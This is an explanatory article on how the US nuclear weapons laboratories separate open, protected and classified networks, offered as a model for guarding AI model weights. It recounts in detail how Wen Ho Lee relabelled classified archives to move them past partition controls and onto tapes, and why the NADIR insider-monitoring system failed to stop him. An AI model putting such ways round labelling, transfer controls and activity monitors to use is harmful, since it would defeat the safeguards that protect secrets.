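# Open, protected and classified computer networks at the US nuclear weapons laboratories, and their use as a model for isolating AI model weights

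## What the laboratories protect and how their networks are named

The three US nuclear weapons laboratories are Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, and Sandia National Laboratories, which has its main sites in both states. Los Alamos and Livermore design the nuclear explosives, and Sandia engineers most of the other parts of a weapon. Since the United States stopped explosive testing in 1992, the laboratories have relied heavily on computer simulation to judge whether the weapons in the stockpile still work. Each laboratory runs several computer networks and separates them by the sensitivity of their contents. The same arrangement could also be used to protect AI model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

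A tier is a network or group of networks that may hold information up to a stated sensitivity. Outside collaborators can reach the open tier. The protected tier is also unclassified, but it may hold sensitive information and has stronger access controls. Only the classified tier may hold classified information. Public documents describe the two unclassified tiers far better than the classified one.

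The federal government owns the laboratories, and companies run them under contract to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), an agency inside the Department of Energy. The government established NNSA in 2000 in response to management difficulties in the weapons programmes, including the laboratories' security programmes, according to *Information Security* (2008), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit agency. Los Alamos National Security, LLC ran Los Alamos in 2011, but by 2020 the contractor was Triad National Security, LLC, according to *HPC Infrastructure Security* (Martinez, Connor and colleagues, 2020). A Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia, and Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC runs Livermore.

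The three weapons laboratories need the internet because they also do a great deal of ordinary science and business. GAO counted about 2 million e-mails a month arriving at the main unclassified network at Los Alamos, excluding spam, and about 1 million going out. Roadrunner, a Los Alamos supercomputer that was once the fastest in the world, ran unclassified studies of HIV's family tree and the structure of the universe. *High-Performance Computing at Los Alamos* (Mohd-Yusof, 2011) lists the same machine among the classified systems. Unclassified work needs partners who will never hold a clearance. Gomez and Gossage (2002), in *Sandia Extended Network Design Requirements*, planned a separate Sandia network for university and industry collaborators who might not qualify for accounts on the restricted one. The planners of the Livermore Valley Open Campus, an unclassified research site shared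 by Livermore and Sandia, argued that problems such as cyber security and energy security required closer ties to private companies.

### Levels, categories and clearances

Classified information in the United States has a level and a category. The level reflects how much damage disclosure would do, and rises from Confidential to Secret to Top Secret. The category reflects the subject and the legal basis for classification. The most important category at a weapons laboratory is Restricted Data, which Sandia National Laboratories' *Getting Started with Classified* defines as data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), or the use of that material to produce energy. Formerly Restricted Data, despite its name, is still classified and mainly covers the military use of nuclear weapons, including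 their yields and storage locations. National Security Information covers most other classified government information.

The same classification level can mean different things in different categories. According to an account published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), information must threaten about as much damage to count as Secret Restricted Data as it does to count as Top Secret National Security Information. Clearance rules are also stricter for Restricted Data than for National Security Information at the same level. The Department of Energy has its own clearance terms, Q and L, because it grants access to Restricted Data and special nuclear material as well as to ordinary secrets. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses the same letters. Under its *Access permitted under "Q" or "L" access authorization*, an L holder may see most Secret National Security Information but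 only Confidential Restricted Data, and access to Secret Restricted Data requires a Q.

A Q clearance does not give access to all classified information, as the Department of Energy (2022) warns applicants. The department describes a clearance as a finding that a person is eligible for access. The holder also needs a job-related reason, known as the "need to know". For weapon design data, the department also divides the subject into numbered "Sigma" categories, each with its own approval.

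Derivative classifiers are employees trained and authorised to decide whether a document is classified by judging it against official guidance. Gibson and Lunn (2026) write in *Protecting knowledge* that much of the information at Los Alamos is classified, particularly on nuclear weapons. The judgment is often hard, and Sandia trains its classifiers on particular technologies because a fact that is harmless in one programme can be secret in another. Harmless facts can also become secret in combination. In *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security*, Landwehr (1981) gives the example of a photograph of the Statue of Liberty and a caption giving the location of a secret weapon, which could each be unclassified but might be Top Secret together.

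Below the classified levels lies controlled unclassified information (CUI), which law or policy still requires the laboratories to protect. Sandia National Laboratories (2025) tells its staff to release CUI only to authorised people with a lawful governmental purpose, and to give the same protection to documents with the older marking "Official Use Only". Two kinds of sensitive unclassified information come up repeatedly in the laboratories' network rules:

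- Unclassified controlled nuclear information (UCNI) covers details of nuclear facilities, materials and weapons that could help a thief, a saboteur or a bomb-maker.
- Naval nuclear propulsion information (NNPI) concerns the reactors that drive US submarines and aircraft carriers. Some NNPI is classified; the unclassified part is what matters for the protected tier.

GAO found unclassified controlled nuclear information (UCNI) and naval nuclear propulsion information (NNPI) on the main unclassified network at Los Alamos, beside export-controlled data and employees' Social Security numbers. An open laboratory can refuse such material. Berkeley Lab, a Department of Energy laboratory that does unclassified research, prohibits UCNI, NNPI and all classified information on its systems. The weapons laboratories must handle this sensitive unclassified material, so they need a protected tier between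 the open and classified ones.

### No reading up, no writing down

Officials wrote most of these rules for paper in safes. Because a shared computer is not passive like a safe, the US Air Force paid in the early 1970s for research into what "secure" should mean inside a machine. In the best-known answer, *Secure Computer Systems*, Bell and LaPadula (1973) of the MITRE Corporation defined a compromise as access to information by someone without the right clearance or the need to know. They set out to certify that no compromise could occur within the computer.

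The model that grew out of their reports has subjects, which are running programs acting for users, and objects, such as files. Each object has a classification. Each subject has a clearance and also a current level, which can be lower than the clearance but never higher. In Landwehr's summary two rules then govern every access:

- **No reading up.** A program may read a file only if the program's level is at least as high as the file's.
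- **No writing down.** A program may write to a file only if the file's level is at least as high as the program's current level.

In a system with three levels, Unclassified, Confidential and Secret, a program running at Confidential can read Unclassified and Confidential files but not Secret ones. It can write to Confidential files, and it can add to Secret files without seeing what is in them, but it cannot write to Unclassified files.

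Together, the two rules prevent programs from copying information to a lower level. If a program p copies something from file a to file b, reading requires level(a) ≤ level(p) and writing requires level(p) ≤ level(b), so level(a) ≤ level(b). The same holds from the first file to the last in any chain of copies, provided that nobody changes the levels along the way. Bell and LaPadula added a principle against changing the levels of files in use. The levels also account for need to know. A full security level is a sensitivity level plus a set of subject compartments, and one level is "at least as high" as another only if it matches or exceeds the other's sensitivity and includes all of its compartments.

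The ban on writing down applies even to people the government trusts with a Secret clearance, because the software they use may not be trustworthy. Landwehr describes a program that displays a document and, without the user's knowledge, makes a copy for the program's author, who has no clearance. Under the ban, the program can write the copy only to a file at the same level as the document or higher, where the author cannot read it.

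The ban on writing down applies even to harmless information. Suppose a physicist uses a Secret supercomputer to calculate how copper melts under pressure, and wants to publish the curve. The job ran at Secret, so it could write its output only to a file at Secret or above. Moving that file to an unclassified network counts as writing down, which is forbidden whatever the file contains, because the model is based only on classification levels. Bell and LaPadula therefore allowed for "trusted subjects", programs exempt from the ban because their designers have reason to believe that they will not leak information. Landwehr points out that reclassifying, sanitising and downgrading information all depend on this exemption, and that the model gives little guidance on which programs should have it.

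A laboratory that computes on classified machines and also publishes therefore needs a controlled exception to its rule against moving information from classified to unclassified systems. Sandia instructs staff who are unsure how to mark something they have produced on a classified system to mark it at the highest level and category for which the system is approved, until a derivative classifier reviews it. Any export to an unclassified system must go through an "Authorized Transfer Point". A weapons laboratory thus relies on a person's judgment for much of what Bell and LaPadula trusted a program to do.

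A low-to-high transfer, from a less sensitive tier to a more sensitive one, needs no such exemption, but the transferred file can still carry a hostile program. The two rules protect only secrecy, and Landwehr lists unauthorised modification as a separate threat.

### Firewalls, one-way links and air gaps

The Bell–LaPadula rules describe which flows a system should permit. They leave open what physically stands between two networks, and three different things can.

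The first definition of *firewall* in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a gateway that limits access between networks according to local security policy. Traffic still passes through a firewall, usually in both directions, and the protection is only as good as the policy and the software that applies it.

A one-way link, or data diode, lets data travel in only one direction. NIST's *Data Diode* entry lists "unidirectional gateway" as another name. If engineers install one to carry data from an unclassified network to a classified one, no data can return along that path, so the ban on writing data down to a lower classification level holds there regardless of what the software does.

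The official US definition of an air gap, which the federal cybersecurity agency CISA (2020) reproduces in a glossary, requires that the systems have no physical connection and that data cross only manually, under human control. People tend to forget the second part. An air gap allows a steady traffic of disks and memory sticks, and does not by itself defend against the person carrying them.

An air gap can separate a network from some networks but not others. Mohd-Yusof described the classified network at Los Alamos as physically disconnected from any other, but the three laboratories' classified computers are connected to one another. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory publishes instructions, current as of October 2025, for logging in directly from a classified Livermore machine to a classified one at Los Alamos. *Network Operations at Sandia National Laboratories* (Rarick, 2007) includes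 diagrams of a wide-area network for the weapons simulation programme that joined the laboratories over lines from the telephone company Qwest, with an encryptor at each site. "Disconnected" must therefore mean disconnected from less sensitive networks. The classified tier spans several sites in two states, and an intruder or a dishonest employee inside it would not necessarily be confined to one laboratory.

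### The names

The Los Alamos names in the table come from Mohd-Yusof and the Sandia names from Rarick. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory lists its zones on a public page, where the classified facility appears as the "Secure Compute Facility".

| Tier | Los Alamos | Livermore | Sandia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Turquoise, or Open Collaborative Network (OCN) | Collaboration Zone (CZ) | Sandia Open Network (SON) |
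| Protected | Yellow, or Unclassified Protected Network (UPN) | Restricted Zone (RZ) | Sandia Restricted Network (SRN) |
| Classified | Red, or Secure Restricted Network (SRN) | Secure Computing Facility (SCF) | Sandia Classified Network (SCN) |

The rows match only roughly. Livermore's two zones belong to its supercomputing centre, whereas Sandia's networks serve the whole laboratory, including desktops. In 2007 Rarick counted more than 26,000 machines on Sandia's restricted network, about 3,800 on the classified network and 2,900 on the open one. About 1,100 more classified machines were not connected to any network. In 2008 GAO found four unclassified networks at Los Alamos, including one for the laboratory's public presence on the internet and one where visitors could check their e-mail.

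The abbreviation SRN appears twice in the table with different meanings, and confusing them is a serious error. At Los Alamos it has meant the Secure Restricted Network, which is classified. At Sandia it means the Sandia Restricted Network, which is unclassified. Sandia National Laboratories tells visitors that users can browse the internet from it. The Sandia usage is current. The April 2025 revision of Sandia National Laboratories' *Non-Possessing Subcontractor Security Requirements Plan* (2013) directs readers to the official copy on the SRN. Someone who took SRN in the Los Alamos sense would conclude that an ordinary contractor form is stored on a weapons network. SCN is also somewhat ambiguous, because Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Overview* of access to the three laboratories' machines uses it for Livermore's classified side as well as Sandia's.

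Colours are more misleading, because they look like a common code. Yellow means roughly the same thing at Los Alamos and Livermore, a restricted unclassified network. But Livermore's *Computer Access* page also lists a blue network for foreign nationals and a green one for visitors, and neither colour is among the three that Mohd-Yusof lists for Los Alamos. Meanings also change within a laboratory. Livermore's unclassified supercomputers were once part of its yellow network, but the laboratory later announced that it would move them into separate zones. At Los Alamos, Turquoise in 2011 was a single collaborative network that did not allow export-controlled data. By October 2025 the name covered both a Collaborative Enclave and a Restricted Enclave, which are accessed differently.

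## Los Alamos to 1999: one network in partitions, and how Wen Ho Lee crossed them

The colours had other meanings at Los Alamos in the 1980s and 1990s, when classified and unclassified work shared a single network. Los Alamos National Laboratory publicly described this network, the Integrated Computing Network (ICN), as "multi-security level". It joined supercomputers, file storage, printers and office terminals. The laboratory divided it into four partitions and assigned each host computer to only one. *NADIR* (Jackson, DuBois and Stallings, 1990) describes what each partition was for. The colours in the table come from the *Indictment* of Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos weapons scientist, filed in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico in December 1999.

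| Partition | Colour | Most sensitive work allowed | Nearest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Green | Unclassified and not sensitive | Open |
| Administrative | Blue | Sensitive unclassified, including personal data | Protected |
| National Security | Yellow | Classified work for the Defense Department | Classified |
| Secure | Red | Classified work for the Department of Energy, including weapon design | Classified |

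Yellow therefore meant classified in 1990, the opposite of its later meaning at Los Alamos.

A small set of dedicated computers enforced the partitions. They were physically protected, ran no users' programs, and were the only machines allowed to serve more than one partition. One of them, the Network Security Controller, checked every logon. It admitted a user to a partition only if the user had a valid password, a sufficient clearance and a terminal in a suitably secured area. Green users needed no clearance, and red users needed a Q clearance.

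Physical security was also strict. The best account of it is the Attorney General's Review Team's *Final Report* (2000), the Justice Department's internal review of the Lee case, led by federal prosecutor Randy Bellows. Lee worked in X Division, which designed thermonuclear weapons. He had two workstations in his office, one for the division's secure network and one for its open network, and neither had a hard drive that could store files. To connect to the secure network, he plugged a workstation into a port inside a lockbox on the wall, and he had to unplug it at the end of each day. The division's servers were in alarmed vaults that he could enter only with an escort.

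Because the workstations stored nothing, files were kept on central machines. The largest store was the Common File System, which *A Network File Storage System* (Collins, Devaney and Willbanks) presented as the file management and mass storage system for the whole laboratory network. The original *Common File System specifications* called for more than a trillion bits (about 125 gigabytes) of on-line storage and several times that in the archive. Until January 1995, it held the files of every partition. A weapon code and a published data table could be in the same physical store, and only a designation in the system's records distinguished the red file from the green one.

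### How a file changed colour

Every file in the Common File System had both a partition and a classification level. The indictment sets out the rules that governed red and green files:

- A red file could exist only in a red directory. A green file could exist in a green directory or a red one.
- A user on a red machine could work with green files. A user on a green machine could not open red files.
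- A user could turn a green file into a red one, which the laboratory called up-partitioning.
- A user could turn a red file into a green one, which was down-partitioning, but only from a red machine and only after a person with a Q clearance had marked the file as unclassified.

The first three rules amount to the ban on reading up in Bell and LaPadula's model. The fourth was the laboratory's exception to the model's ban on writing down.

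The physicist who wants to publish the melting curve of copper has an unclassified program and unclassified input data in a green directory. The red partition has more computing power, so the physicist logs on there, reads the green files and runs the job. The output goes into a red directory. The physicist looks through it, finds only the curve, and changes the file's header to mark it unclassified. Until June 1994, the next step was to log on to Machine C, a computer used only for down-partitioning. Machine C read the header and changed the file's designation from red to green. The physicist could then save the file in a green directory, fetch it from an open machine and send it to a journal.

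This was ordinary traffic. *NADIR* (Hochberg, Jackson and colleagues, 1992), a later paper on the same security project, reports around 200 events a week on the Security Assurance Machine, the node that handled down-partitioning. This was evidently the computer that investigators later knew as Machine C.

Machine C rejected any file whose header was still marked "secret", and it could not change a header itself. But the user could change the header beforehand, and Machine C did not check the file's contents. The laboratory made the Q-cleared user responsible for verifying the contents, and nobody else had to review them until later procedures added a second reviewer. Bell and LaPadula's model depends on security levels staying fixed, but at Los Alamos anyone with a Q clearance and an account on the red partition could change a file's level by editing its header.

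The people who ran the network's security knew they were making such compromises. Jackson and colleagues wrote that some known vulnerabilities were impractical to close, because the laboratory had to balance security against reasonably convenient service to its users. They also warned that insiders can abuse even very secure systems. To counter this, the laboratory recorded what users did and looked for suspicious patterns in the records.

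### The 1993 and 1994 transfers

Lee came from Taiwan, became a US citizen in 1974 and joined Los Alamos in 1978. He specialised in the mathematics of fluid flow and worked on several of the codes that simulate nuclear explosions. He held a Q clearance, so the network correctly gave him access to the red partition. Attorney General Janet Reno and FBI Director Louis Freeh gave Congress the fullest public account of what he did there. Their *Statement for the Record* (Reno and Freeh, 2000) reports that Lee's lawyers had conceded the transfers long before the indictment and disputed only his intent. How he made the transfers is therefore better established than most of what the government alleged about him.

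Lee usually worked in this order:

1. On the red side he gathered classified files into TAR archives, a common format in which one file holds many others, and saved them in his red directories.
2. He saved the archives with an extra instruction, "CL=U", which set the classification level to unclassified.
3. He used Machine C to down-partition the relabelled archives.
4. He saved them in his green directories, one of which he had named KF1.
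5. He usually deleted the interim copies, marked unclassified, from his red directories.
6. He copied the archives from the green side to portable tape cartridges.

In some cases he moved the files down first and built the archive on a green machine.

The last step got around a separate control. In 1993 and 1994 individual scientists in X Division did not have tape drives, and a division computer specialist had to help anyone who wanted to write a tape. Lee went instead to an employee in another division, who had a drive and showed him how to use it. That employee's computer could not reach the red partition, so it should have been useless for copying secrets, but Lee's files were already green. The false label had let the files through Machine C, and it also let Lee make a tape without the specialist present.

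Lee could not have done this by accident. Reno and Freeh said the downloading took nearly 40 hours over 70 different days, and the file system's records showed that he spent more hours on failed attempts. His notebook at home contained keystroke-by-keystroke instructions for copying the files to tape.

The indictment lists 19 archives, 17 of which were copied onto nine tapes. The other two were the supercomputer version of a leading design code and a bundle containing that same archive. Their absence from the tapes gave little protection, because another archive held a version of the code that would run unmodified on an ordinary Sun workstation. The whole collection came to more than 806 megabytes, according to the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Department of Justice Oversight's *Report on the Government's Handling of the Investigation and Prosecution* (2001). It would have fit on six tapes,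 since each cartridge held 150 megabytes. The government equated the collection to 400,000 pages, or about 2,000 characters a page.

The archives contained three kinds of material that a weapon designer needs together. Source codes simulate the explosion. Input files give the dimensions and materials of particular weapons, and a senior X Division official compared them to electronic blueprints. Data files describe how those materials behave at extreme temperatures and densities. Stephen Younger, who directed the laboratory's nuclear weapons work, testified that the codes and data on the tapes amounted to a complete design capability that someone could install elsewhere. The collection had previously existed only at Los Alamos and Livermore.

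Several archives mixed classified and unclassified files. One contained 55 files, of which 42 were unclassified. Another contained 14, of which two were Secret Restricted Data, one on how materials respond to pressure and heat and one on how they absorb radiation. Even an honest reviewer who opened a few files in such an archive could have concluded that all of it was unclassified. The system attached one label to the whole archive and could not check that the label was right for every file.

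Once the archives were green, anyone with Lee's password and his "Z number", the identifier on every employee's badge, could open the directory over the internet from any country, even without a clearance. The files stayed there until early 1999. In March 1998 Lee asked the computer help desk how to connect from overseas and then travelled to Taiwan. The Attorney General's Review Team cited testimony that from there he opened the archive of 14 files and copied two unclassified ones to the computer he was using. The FBI could not tell from the available logs whether he, or someone else using his password, had taken anything classified in the same way.

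### The tape made after the networks separated

Los Alamos retired Machine C in June 1994. In January 1995 it split the Common File System into a red store and a green store on separate networks, with what the review team called an air gap between them. After that, no command could change a file from red to green inside a shared archive. To move an unclassified file off the secure side, staff had to carry it on a floppy disk or tape cartridge. FBI agent Michael Lowe described the succession of transfer methods in an application to search Lee's home (Lowe, 1999, *Affidavit*). According to Lowe, the laboratory added a transfer system called Mercury in 1996 that recorded the names of the files it moved, but staff could still use disks and cartridges.

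In 1997 Lee made another tape, which he called Tape N. By then the laboratory allowed users to attach tape drives directly to secure machines, so he copied the files straight from the red side to the cartridge, without relabeling anything, using a transfer machine or borrowing a colleague's computer. Tape N held the current version of the most up-to-date code for a weapon's primary, the first stage, whose explosion sets off the second. It also held an input file for a specific modern primary and a table of material properties that the laboratory had developed that year. Reno and Freeh said this newer material would have made the 1993 and 1994 tapes much more useful.

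Tape N is the more important case for judging air gaps, because it shows that protection against an insider depended on who could write to a tape. The 1995 separation worked as intended, and Lee could no longer have put secret files within reach of the internet by relabelling them. But the laboratory had also relaxed its control over tape drives, so a cleared employee could copy secrets to a portable tape more easily than on the shared network.

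### What the monitoring recorded

In 1989, laboratory staff started work on the Network Anomaly Detection and Intrusion Reporter (NADIR), a program for detecting unusual behavior by insiders. Security staff had been searching printouts of the logs for anything strange, but the logs were too long for people to read. The record of logons alone grew by 12,000 to 14,000 entries each weekday.

By 1992 NADIR read the logs of three of the network's dedicated machines: the one that controlled logons, the Common File System and the node for down-partitioning. Each week it compiled a profile of every user. Hochberg and colleagues' list of what these profiles contained reads almost like a description of Lee's transfers. NADIR counted each user's successful and failed attempts to move files between partitions, by destination, time of day, and weekday or weekend. It also listed the files each user had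 tried to open. It then tested the profile against rules that security experts had helped to write. Every user began the week with a "Level-of-Interest" of zero, and each rule the profile matched added points according to its importance. The program reported the users with the highest totals to the auditors. *Misuse and intrusion detection at Los Alamos National Laboratory* describes a later version that also covered four Cray supercomputers.

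In August 1993, NADIR produced a report on Lee because he was moving a large number of files, but nobody contacted him about it. The Attorney General's Review Team learned that one investigator was responsible for following up thousands of reports a year. Many scientists were also moving files at the time to prepare for the split of the Common File System, and laboratory staff accepted that as enough to explain unusual transfers from red to green.

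The Department of Energy later told the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Department of Justice Oversight that an average of 180 users a week exceeded NADIR's thresholds, which would be about 9,400 alerts a year. If the network still had the nearly 4,000 users that Hochberg and colleagues reported in 1992, about one user in 22 triggered an alert in a typical week. The subcommittee accepted that 180 was a substantial number, and suggested the less laborious step of checking each week whether any of the people flagged were already under investigation. That check would not have caught Lee in August 1993, when the FBI had no open case on him, but it might have caught him the following spring.

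NADIR's records for 1994 are missing, so nobody can check whether it flagged him again. The subcommittee assumed that it must have, but it may not have, because a transfer from red to green did not raise an alarm by itself. NADIR compared users with their own past behaviour, so a person who moved files steadily for months could have come to look normal.

More fundamentally, NADIR measured activity and could not judge the contents of files. The review team described logs that recorded who did what to which file and when, although Reno and Freeh told Congress that the audit system had also tracked the files' content. Even so, Los Alamos scientists told investigators that they would have recognised many of the files as classified from their names alone. The file system's logs went back to 1993 and held evidence of what Lee had done. A laboratory employee estimated that in 1996 it would have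 taken between a week and two months to write a program that could extract one user's history from them.

The FBI opened a preliminary inquiry into Lee in April 1994, after a Chinese delegation visited Los Alamos and it emerged that he knew a senior Chinese weapons scientist whom he had never reported meeting. Lee kept moving files to the green side for more than a month after the inquiry opened. The FBI let the inquiry lapse in 1995, then opened a full investigation in May 1996 into whether he had given China information about the W-88, a modern US warhead.

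In November 1996, FBI agents in Albuquerque asked headquarters whether they could search Lee's computer. A lawyer there answered that they would need a court order unless the computer displayed a banner warning users about monitoring. The exception for banners was missing from the advice that reached New Mexico. X Division's machines did display banners, though the agents believed they did not, and on April 19, 1995 Lee had signed forms consenting to monitoring. The Attorney General's Review Team wrote that the FBI was "literally just one question away" from learning this.

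The team concluded that the FBI should have searched in 1996, 1997 and 1998, and might have caught Lee making Tape N. It also thought the FBI should have searched in 1994, though it called that a closer question. These judgments benefit from hindsight, because the agents were looking for a leak about one warhead and several knew little about computers. But the team's central point does not depend on hindsight. The FBI knew in 1994 of an allegation that Lee had helped Chinese scientists with codes and software, and it did not look at the system on which he wrote them.

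NADIR played no part in the discovery. In December 1998 officials barred Lee from his section of X Division after he disclosed previously unreported contacts with Chinese scientists. He tried to get back in 18 times over the following weeks, including once at 3:30 a.m. on Christmas Eve. On January 4 he asked the computer help desk to restore his access to the division's secure server. The help desk staff did not know that security officials had cut it off, and they reactivated his account. Between January 20 and February 10 he deleted more than 360 files from his green directories. When backup copies remained, he called the help desk again, and its staff told him how to remove them.

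In March 1999 Lee consented to a search of his offices. In a notebook, investigators found a printed list of the files in his KF1 directory. An X Division scientist recognised the names, tried to open the files and found most of them gone. The laboratory recovered them from backups by the end of the month, and classified computing was then halted.

### The prosecution and the plea

The laboratory had dismissed Lee on March 8. A federal grand jury indicted him on December 10, 1999, on 59 counts. Twenty-nine accused him of tampering with or removing Restricted Data, ten of acquiring it, ten of unlawfully gathering national defence information, and ten of keeping it. Thirty-nine of the counts alleged that he meant to injure the United States and benefit a foreign nation, a far graver accusation than mishandling files. No count charged him with espionage in the ordinary sense of giving secrets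 to someone, whether about the W-88 or anything else. Reno and Freeh acknowledged that the FBI had found no direct evidence that he passed classified information to a foreign government.

Lee publicly explained the copies as backups of his work. The timing gives this some support, since the laboratory was reorganising its storage and other scientists were moving files too. But his colleagues were prepared to testify that he did not need much of the material for his work, and that nobody had a legitimate reason to assemble whole sets of codes that way or to put them on tape.

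A second argument was that passwords protected the green directories. Lee's former supervisor told Lowe that only the system administrator and the employee with the right Z number and password could open files there. The files were therefore less exposed than they would have been on a public website. But the green side was still an inadequate place for nuclear secrets, because someone abroad could reach it with just a stolen password, which was not possible on the red side.

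The defence also disputed how secret the material was. When Lee moved it, much of it was marked "Protect as Restricted Data", a handling label for bulky computer output that nobody had fully reviewed. Officials formally classified it as Secret or Confidential only later. His lawyers argued that much of it was already public. Reno and Freeh replied that the defence's experts had not examined the tapes and that the Department of Energy had never changed its assessment. The original marking matters more to how guilty Lee was than to whether he followed the rules, since a user could down-partition a file only after verifying that it contained nothing classified, and an unreviewed file had not met that test.

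The government never had to prove its case, because Lee pleaded guilty on September 13, 2000, to one count of unlawfully retaining national defence information. Judge Parker sentenced him to the 278 days he had already spent in jail, where he was held in solitary confinement and shackled whenever he left his cell. Parker told him that he had been "terribly wronged by being held in custody pretrial" in demeaning conditions, and said that the executive branch had led the court astray in December 1999.

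Several things had gone wrong for the prosecution. The lead FBI agent had to correct his earlier testimony about what Lee had told a colleague when asking to use the colleague's computer. Parker had also ruled for the defence in the first dispute over classified evidence, and prosecutors feared that a trial would force them to reveal weapon secrets in open court. Reno and Freeh said that they could have proved every count, and that they accepted the plea because it obliged Lee to explain under oath what had happened to the tapes.

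Whether Lee's ancestry influenced the investigation remained in dispute. Reno and Freeh denied it, and the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Department of Justice Oversight called the allegation unfounded. Yet in its application to search his house, the FBI had argued that Chinese intelligence "virtually always" targets ethnic Chinese with access to the information it wants. The subcommittee sharply criticized the competence of the investigation, and wrote that neither the government nor Lee had enough credibility left to give a definitive account.

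The tapes remain the largest gap in that account. Ten held classified data. Investigators recovered three from the office Lee had moved to after leaving X Division. In February 1999, after learning of the investigation, he had deleted only the classified files from one of these. The other seven, including Tape N, were missing when the grand jury indicted him. Shortly before the plea, Lee disclosed that he had also made copies, so the number missing could have been 14 or more. Lee's side said that he had destroyed them. The subcommittee still listed the tapes as missing in December 2001.

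## 1999 to 2007: classified computing halted, disk drives removed, and leaks by memory stick and e-mail

On April 2, 1999, days after Los Alamos recovered the files that Lee had deleted, Energy Secretary Bill Richardson ordered Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia to stop all classified computing. He let them restart two weeks later. At the end of the month Richardson (1999), in *Statement by Secretary of Energy Bill Richardson*, listed what the laboratories had changed:

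- Staff could no longer move information from the classified side to the unclassified side within a work area. The laboratories had installed hardware barriers, including tamper-proof seals over hard drives.
- Anyone moving an unclassified file off a classified computer needed authorisation from two people.
- The laboratories applied the "need to know" more strictly when they granted access, and set up automated monitoring to enforce it.
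- By the end of that week, they also had to be running software that scanned unclassified files and outgoing e-mail for classified content.

The two-person rule addressed the weakness Lee had used in 1993 and 1994, when he vouched for his own files, and the barriers addressed the way he made Tape N, by writing it directly from the secure side. The Los Angeles Times reported in *FBI Sends Experts on Chinese Spying to Los Alamos Lab* that until that April, only the rules stopped an employee from e-mailing classified material or carrying it out in a briefcase. Los Alamos had split its red and green file stores in 1995, so this slightly overstates the case, but it fairly describes how Tape N left the building.

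The laboratories' joint programme became known as the Tri-Lab nine-point plan. Its main purpose was to keep classified information from migrating to unclassified systems. Richardson wanted controls that would make such migration physically impossible, according to Friedman's *Selected Controls over Classified Information at the Los Alamos National Laboratory*, a 2006 inquiry by the Energy Department's inspector general. His instructions also covered ports, the sockets on a computer that accept other devices. Sealing a hard drive does little good if a user can plug a second drive into a port.

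The department ordered the port controls at the laboratories under its Albuquerque office, but neither it nor NNSA ever made them standing policy. Seven years later, the department's rules for classified computers still dated from 1999.

Glenn Podonsky, who ran the department's independent inspection office, testified in October 1999 that the protection of classified computers was adequate at Los Alamos and generally adequate at Sandia, and that both laboratories were making progress on the nine points. The hearing was published as the House Committee on Commerce's *The State of Security at the Department of Energy's Nuclear Weapon Laboratories* (2000). The subcommittee's chairman, Fred Upton, was more critical. He said that inspectors had identified most of the same computer problems five years earlier, and that the laboratories and the department had replied that computer security was not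 worth the cost.

### The Los Alamos firewall

Los Alamos also finished a firewall around its unclassified network in March 1999, though not because of Lee. Planning had begun in 1997, and the laboratory's director, John Browne, ordered better protection for unclassified computers in December 1998. The firewall blocked public access to most of the laboratory's roughly 17,000 networked devices, including desktop computers, printers and supercomputers, according to Route Fifty's *DOE builds firewall at lab to fend off hackers*. The laboratory moved its public information onto about 150 web servers outside the firewall.

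The engineers built their own system of routers, proxy servers and other devices spread across the network, because the laboratory had many subnetworks and no single commercial product had all the features they needed. The open and protected segments still shared the same backbone, and a single router could serve both. Engineers defined the boundary between them in the settings of each router or switch. This separation was much weaker than the air gap around the classified network, because a mistake in one device's settings could open a path between the segments.

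Podonsky's inspectors tested Los Alamos that August and found the firewall effective against hackers. Podonsky said managers there had resisted a firewall for years because it was inconvenient. The main remaining weakness was inside the firewall, where foreign nationals had accounts on an unclassified network with many exploitable flaws. Such a firewall might have made Lee's green directories harder to reach from abroad, but it could not have stopped him from putting secret files there. Sandia still needed to strengthen the firewall between its sensitive unclassified network and the internet.

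### Diskless workstations

The next failures involved objects that people could carry. In 2000 the laboratory's Nuclear Emergency Search Team, which responds to nuclear threats, lost two hard drives with a large amount of sensitive nuclear information. The loss led Richardson to commission an outside review, the Department of Energy's *Science and Security*. According to the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, the drives turned up weeks later behind a copying machine.

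An obvious remedy was to stop giving users classified disks. POGO obtained documents from an August 2000 meeting at Livermore that set out a plan to do this across the weapons complex in less than six months for $10 million to $15 million. POGO wrote that NNSA dropped the plan. The department revived the idea in May 2004, when Energy Secretary Spencer Abraham proposed "diskless workstations for classified computing over the next five years", according to SpaceDaily's *Venturcom Will Protect Data At DOE Nuclear Complex*.

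Within weeks Los Alamos reported more disks missing, according to a timeline compiled by Nextgov (2004). The laboratory's director suspended most work on July 16, citing safety and security, and a week later the department halted all operations that used the most sensitive removable media. Los Alamos estimated that its stand-down cost $121 million. NNSA put the upper bound at $370 million, and GAO considered neither figure accurate. Removing the disks would have cost less than the stand-down even if the planners' estimate in 2000 had been several times too low.

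A diskless workstation keeps no classified data at the user's desk. In one design, the desk has an ordinary computer without a disk, which loads its software and files from a server over the network. In another, the computer sits in a rack in a secure room, and the user has only a screen, keyboard and mouse. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The LANL Super Vault Type Room* (2008) describes the aim as concentrating all storage and processing in highly secured areas and letting users reach them only through the signals a person needs to operate a computer.

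The secure room is usually a "vault-type room", which is alarmed and approved for classified storage. According to a Los Alamos National Laboratory slide presentation, staff lock the computers in heavy racks, and two people must be present whenever anyone opens a rack. To copy files in bulk, a thief would need an accomplice who also held a Q clearance.

This stops a cleared user from making another Tape N, but not from reading a file and photographing the screen. Los Alamos National Laboratory acknowledged this gap in another presentation, which listed the capture of screen, keyboard and mouse data as the only remaining vulnerability and called it "low-bandwidth". That was too optimistic, because a printer can still produce portable copies of files, and a person who already knows a secret can type it on an unclassified computer. Los Alamos officials had confirmed in July 2004 that some employees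 had for months been e-mailing classified information from unclassified computers. Nextgov's *Taming the wild west* (2004) cited the e-mails as a reason that diskless computers would not solve all of the laboratory's problems.

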